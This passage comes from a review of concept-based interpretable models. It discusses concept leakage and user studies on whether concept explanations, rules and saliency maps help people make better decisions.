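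Measuring accuracy alone would not detect leakage, so they designed a score for it. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. Suppose the least relevant concepts give an F1 score of 0.55 with true values and 0.75 with predicted ones. The gap of 0.20 must come from information the names don't account for. The final score averages these gaps over every possible number of concepts, counts negative gaps as zero, and rescales the result to a maximum of 1.

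Debole and colleagues found that the models' labels can differ considerably from those of experts, even when experts wrote the descriptions. The systems often still classified images correctly using poor concepts, and neither high task accuracy nor high concept accuracy reliably indicated good concepts. A developer who replaces human labels with CLIP scores therefore can't use the system's accuracy to check whether the replacement worked.

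Other systems discover concepts and then ask a model to name them. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, warn that choosing the name with the highest CLIP similarity can overlook counterexamples. They recommend automated tests that edit images, for example to find out whether a concept follows colour or shape, and then having a person check the result. Such a check is practical in their system because it keeps only a few dozen concepts.

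### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that uses only a list without "scales" can't identify reptiles reliably, and people will not use an inaccurate model.

He therefore defines benign leakage by two conditions. First, the model's internal values must contain what the image reveals about the class beyond the named concepts. Second, the information about each named concept must be stored where a user overwrites it during an intervention, so that the correction takes full effect. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for mistakes the model makes after every named concept is set to its true value. The other neurons then have to supply only the information that the concepts lack.

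He tested the penalty on CUB with 22 concepts instead of 112. One model had 500 unnamed neurons in addition to the 22 named ones, and the other used independent training and had only the named concepts.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed neurons | Named concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC for the concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The larger model also improved more when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five strongest connections for each species in the larger model and the independent one, and found that an average of 4.3 were the same. Two independent models trained from different starting points shared 4.5, while the large model without the penalty shared 2.0 with the independent one. He concludes that the larger model uses concepts much as the independent one does, and that claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are often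 impossible to test.

The argument about accuracy is convincing, and the experiment refutes the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. The argument about explanations is weaker. Comparing the top five connections ignores the other 517, whose combined weight can exceed that of the five. The larger model must also have been right about at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model got wrong, and a list of the 22 concepts probably explains few of those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either if its concepts are incomplete. But a user still needs to know which answers the concepts explain.

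Some claims about leakage can also be tested. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues knew how much each concept should matter, and the leaking model made one of them look more important than it was. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make interventions fail on unfamiliar data and may help models learn shortcuts, but he treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. That description fits spurious correlations better than reasoning shortcuts, which occur only when a model that uses concepts gets them wrong.

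His strongest example also differs from the bunting example, where the extra information was hidden inside a value called "blue nape". In his model, much of the extra information can be stored in 500 neurons that nobody claims to understand, and a developer can switch those neurons off and count how many answers change.

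## Whether people understand and decide better

Even an accurately named concept is useful only if people can do something with it. Researchers have tested this by asking people which explanations they like, asking them to predict the model's answer, or counting the mistakes they make when deciding with the model's help. The last test can reveal a problem that the first two miss. For example, a birdwatcher might like the rule "blue nape AND grey bill" and correctly predict from it that the model will answer "Painted Bunting", yet accept that answer when the bird is another species.

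### Concepts as advice on emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of decisions, two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. A concept bottleneck model advised them using six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, and "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds.

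Each participant judged ten items with one of four levels of help: none, the model's label alone, the label with the six concepts marked as detected or not, or the label with concepts the participant could switch on and off. Switching a concept updated the label. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, and they didn't tell participants which answers were correct. Because CUB's concept labels are unreliable for single photographs, the researchers used only pictures in which all the model's concepts were clearly visible and checked those labels by hand.

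| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none. With birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but the label alone was not. Neither experiment found a significant difference between concepts and the label alone when comparing them directly. People with editable concepts did better than people without help, but scored only three points more than the 80% they would have got by copying the model's labels.

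An explanation should help most when the model is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, and those who saw only the label 55%. This is the best evidence in the two experiments that seeing concepts helps people catch a model's mistakes, but the difference is barely significant (p = 0.047, where the usual limit is 0.05), and each participant saw only two such emails.

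The bird experiment doesn't repeat this result. Judging from its published averages, people with fixed concepts were right on about 50% of misclassified birds, compared with about 55% for people with only the label and nearly 70% for people with no help. These are rough estimates, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences on these photographs. Still, fixed concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people follow the model more often, which raises accuracy when the model is right. On correctly classified birds, accuracy was 90% with fixed concepts and 74% without help.

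### The people who edited concepts

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The others mostly edited sensibly. In the bird experiment, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email experiment, the figures were 22% and 9%. Most of the model's concept errors therefore stayed uncorrected, whereas the simulated user in the tests by Koh and colleagues always entered the true value.

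When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited the concepts, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% for birds, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). Excluding them made no difference for emails.

The 86% is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more careful people, while the label-only group still included its careless members. The averages imply that the non-editors scored about 77%, so removing them would raise the group's score even if editing had no effect. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since excluding non-editors didn't help with emails. But self-selection could still explain it, because careful people may gain more from looking closely at an unfamiliar sparrow than from rereading an email.

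A comparison between photographs provides somewhat stronger evidence. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. The statistical model accounted for differences in participants' skill and the photographs' difficulty. But participants may have edited more often when they were paying attention, which could also explain the difference. Researchers could settle the question by requiring a randomly chosen half of the participants to check every concept.

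Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. The first two conditions are plausible, but these experiments can't separate their effects, because the email task was familiar and had vague concepts, while the bird task was unfamiliar and had clear ones.

The bird experiment also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group that had no help from the model. Those who remained in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the experiment may understate how much the model helped.

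### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller experiments, one with 104 lay people playing blackjack and one with 12 dermatology clinicians. The blackjack model recognised concepts in a picture of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and then recommended a move. One version recommended the best move in 98.9% of test cases, and a deliberately weakened version did so in 81.3%. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

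| What players saw | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, player edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players with fixed concepts did better than those with only the label (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Editing seemed to help players with the weakened model, but the effect wasn't significant, and again the players chose whether to edit. Each combination of model and type of help had only 13 players. Even with concepts, players often ignored the accurate model's predictions, although copying them would have given players a score of about 99% if the model did as well in their games as in testing.

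The clinicians distinguished melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, with help from a model that classified seven of the ten images correctly. They agreed with the model on 82% of images when they edited no concepts, and with its first answer on 66% of images when they did. Furby and colleagues interpret the 82% as too much trust and consider the 66% better calibrated because it is closer to the model's 70% accuracy. But agreeing at a rate close to the model's accuracy helps only if clinicians disagree with it on the images it gets wrong, and clinicians who edited were hardly more accurate than those who didn't (78.6% against 78.0%).

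Correcting concepts also helped the models less than Koh and colleagues' simulations suggested. People's edits generally made the clinical model's concept values more accurate, but its diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Only the weakened blackjack model clearly benefited. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models rely on different concepts from people. Another reason may be that many edits were experiments. In about half of the clinicians' edits and two thirds of the players' edits, people moved a slider part of the way or changed a concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would react. Bogani and colleagues argue that sliders are confusing for concepts that are either present or absent, so they used switches instead.

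Editing concepts can work well when the user knows the right answer. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, in which people edited the concepts a text recommender used to describe their interests. The recommender's accuracy rose by 20–47%. People can judge their own interests much better than they can judge an unfamiliar skin lesion.

### How many concepts people can check

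Six concepts fit easily on a screen, but many CUB models use 112. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists on 125 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph and marked each listed concept as present or absent. A program then added up the scores of the concepts marked present for each of four types of scene, and participants chose the type they thought the model would predict. Another group saw example images of each type instead of concepts.

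| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

People took longer and missed more as the list grew. The accuracy of their predictions was well above the 25% expected from guessing, but hardly better than with example images, which took less time.

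The prediction figures for concepts measure how often the highest-scoring scene, calculated from the participant's marks, was the model's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concepts lead to that answer, so perfect marks would have given 100%. Errors in recognising concepts therefore caused every wrong prediction, a third of the total. The figures don't measure how well people would combine the concepts in their heads.

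Ramaswamy and colleagues also told participants how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and asked which length they preferred. 82% of those asked chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The paper recommends an upper limit of 32 based mainly on these preferences, although recognition had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts.

### Rules that people have to apply

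*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied which properties of rules make them hard to use. The rules described the food and medicine that imaginary aliens need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables when it rains. Participants had to find a recommendation that fitted the rules, check whether a given one did, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of about 370, mainly those who had passed the practice questions.

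The rule sets had two to ten lines. Some introduced new concepts, which were shorthand names for combinations of conditions. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
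| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts had significant effects in both tasks, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper's text reports a significant effect of length only for food, but the p-values for length in its table are much smaller for medicine. Surprisingly, people were faster when a long condition was written out in full than when it was replaced by a short name. This counts against splitting long rules into named steps, at least when readers are new to the names.

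None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues had set nine terms as the most that laypeople can handle, yet Lage and colleagues found no clear drop in accuracy with rule sets several times that long. However, their participants only had to find the line that applied and were told to put accuracy before speed. Going from two to five terms in each conclusion lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about a third, although this wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

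The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, what-if questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than finding a recommendation, and they answered them less accurately. Working out how correcting "grey bill" would change a prediction is also a what-if question, but if the model has editable concepts, users can make the correction and see the new prediction.

The aliens' rules were always correct, so the experiment tested whether people could apply them, not whether they could detect a bad one. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, asked people to judge explanations from trained models. Their system, SELOR, builds a rule for each input, such as "awesome AND tasty" for a review, and predicts the class from the rule alone. If a rule fits $n$ training examples and a share $\hat{p}$ of them belongs to a class, SELOR estimates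 the probability of that class as

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,n + \beta}{n + K\beta},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and training sets $\beta$. With two classes and $\beta = 1$, a rule that fits ten reviews, nine of them positive, gets a probability of 0.83. One that fits 1,000 reviews, 900 of them positive, gets 0.90. Training therefore favours words that go with one class across many reviews, and such words usually look sensible to a reader.

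Nine native English speakers rated explanations for 50 reviews and for 50 predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated 94.4% of SELOR's explanations as good for reviews and 90.7% for incomes, compared with 89.8% and 42.7% of LIME's. But the raters saw every explanation as a list of features, so the comparison doesn't test whether the logical form of a rule helps. Nobody used the explanations to make a decision either, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

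An example from SELOR shows why plausibility is a poor guide. The word "vegas" appeared in many explanations for positive reviews, although it doesn't seem to express an opinion. When Lee and colleagues stopped SELOR from using it, some explanations improved, but SELOR then misclassified a review with no obvious sign of sentiment. They suggest that "vegas" may have been the most useful word in that review, yet a rater would probably have rejected an explanation that contained it.

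### Maps of where the model looked

No participants in these experiments saw attention weights. The closest evidence comes from Furby and colleagues, who added saliency maps to editable concepts. Clinicians who saw the maps diagnosed 81.7% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't. With six clinicians in each group, this is a difference of four diagnoses out of 60, which wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Clinicians with maps also made 11 edits, compared with 82 by those without. Furby and colleagues suggest that the maps had already given them enough information. However, two clinicians made almost 60 of the 93 edits, so the difference may be due more to them than to the maps.

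The maps did not consistently help people play blackjack. With the accurate model, players who had maps and editable concepts chose the best move about 83% of the time, less often than players with fixed concepts alone. With the weakened model, they chose it between 84% and 87% of the time, depending on whether they edited the concepts.

Furby and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues that let people choose which parts of an image the model should focus on. People who could choose labelled 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

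These results don't show whether attention maps help people detect errors. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often people reject wrong predictions and correct ones, both with and without a map. Maps should help most when the model attends to the wrong part of the image, and least when it uses the wrong property of the right object, as with the grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

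Ratings of explanations are much easier to collect than decisions but can be misleading. Furby and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality of the explanations in a questionnaire with a maximum score of 1. Blackjack players who used the accurate model without explanations gave an average of 0.74, and the highest average in any group was 0.78. The score must therefore reflect something besides the explanations, perhaps general satisfaction with the system. Clinicians gave nearly the same ratings with and without maps (0.67 and 0.68), although their accuracy differed by almost seven points.

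In the alien experiment, people preferred the rules they could apply faster. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers have a reason to like quick tasks, because finishing faster raises their hourly pay. They also cite research on clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much.

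In the experiments of Bogani and colleagues, overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the types of help. But participants who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system does better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. Bogani and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong concepts undermined trust, although people who already doubted the model may also have been more likely to edit. The model did better than the average unaided participant in both tasks. With birds, the people who edited concepts made the best decisions even though they underrated the model on this point.

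### What a test of all three would need

None of these studies shows people concepts, a rule and an attention map together, so they don't test whether the combination works better than its parts. A study that tested this would have to use the same model and predictions throughout and vary only the explanation. A rule is written in terms of concepts, so it can't be shown without them. That leaves seven conditions: no help; the label alone; and the label with a map, with concepts, with concepts and a map, with concepts and a rule, or with all three.

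The model's mistakes should also vary, because each element of the explanation can expose a different kind. A list of concepts can show that the model has classified a grey bill as black, a rule can show that it doesn't use the bill, and a map can show that it took the colour from a branch. If the model made the same kind of mistake on every test image, only one element would look useful. Some participants should also see a map or rule taken from a different image. If they do just as well, any benefit comes from having something to look at, not from what the explanation contains.

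The main result should be the accuracy of people's final decisions, reported separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, and the time they took. It would also be useful to measure which explanations people prefer and how well they predict the model's answer. A last round without help could show whether people had learned something. According to Bogani and colleagues, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) found such an improvement with concept explanations in two games, but with only 15 people per condition. Bogani and colleagues planned for at least 85 per condition. At that size, seven conditions would need about 600 people, and more if the explanations differ by only a point or two in accuracy, as fixed and editable concepts did.
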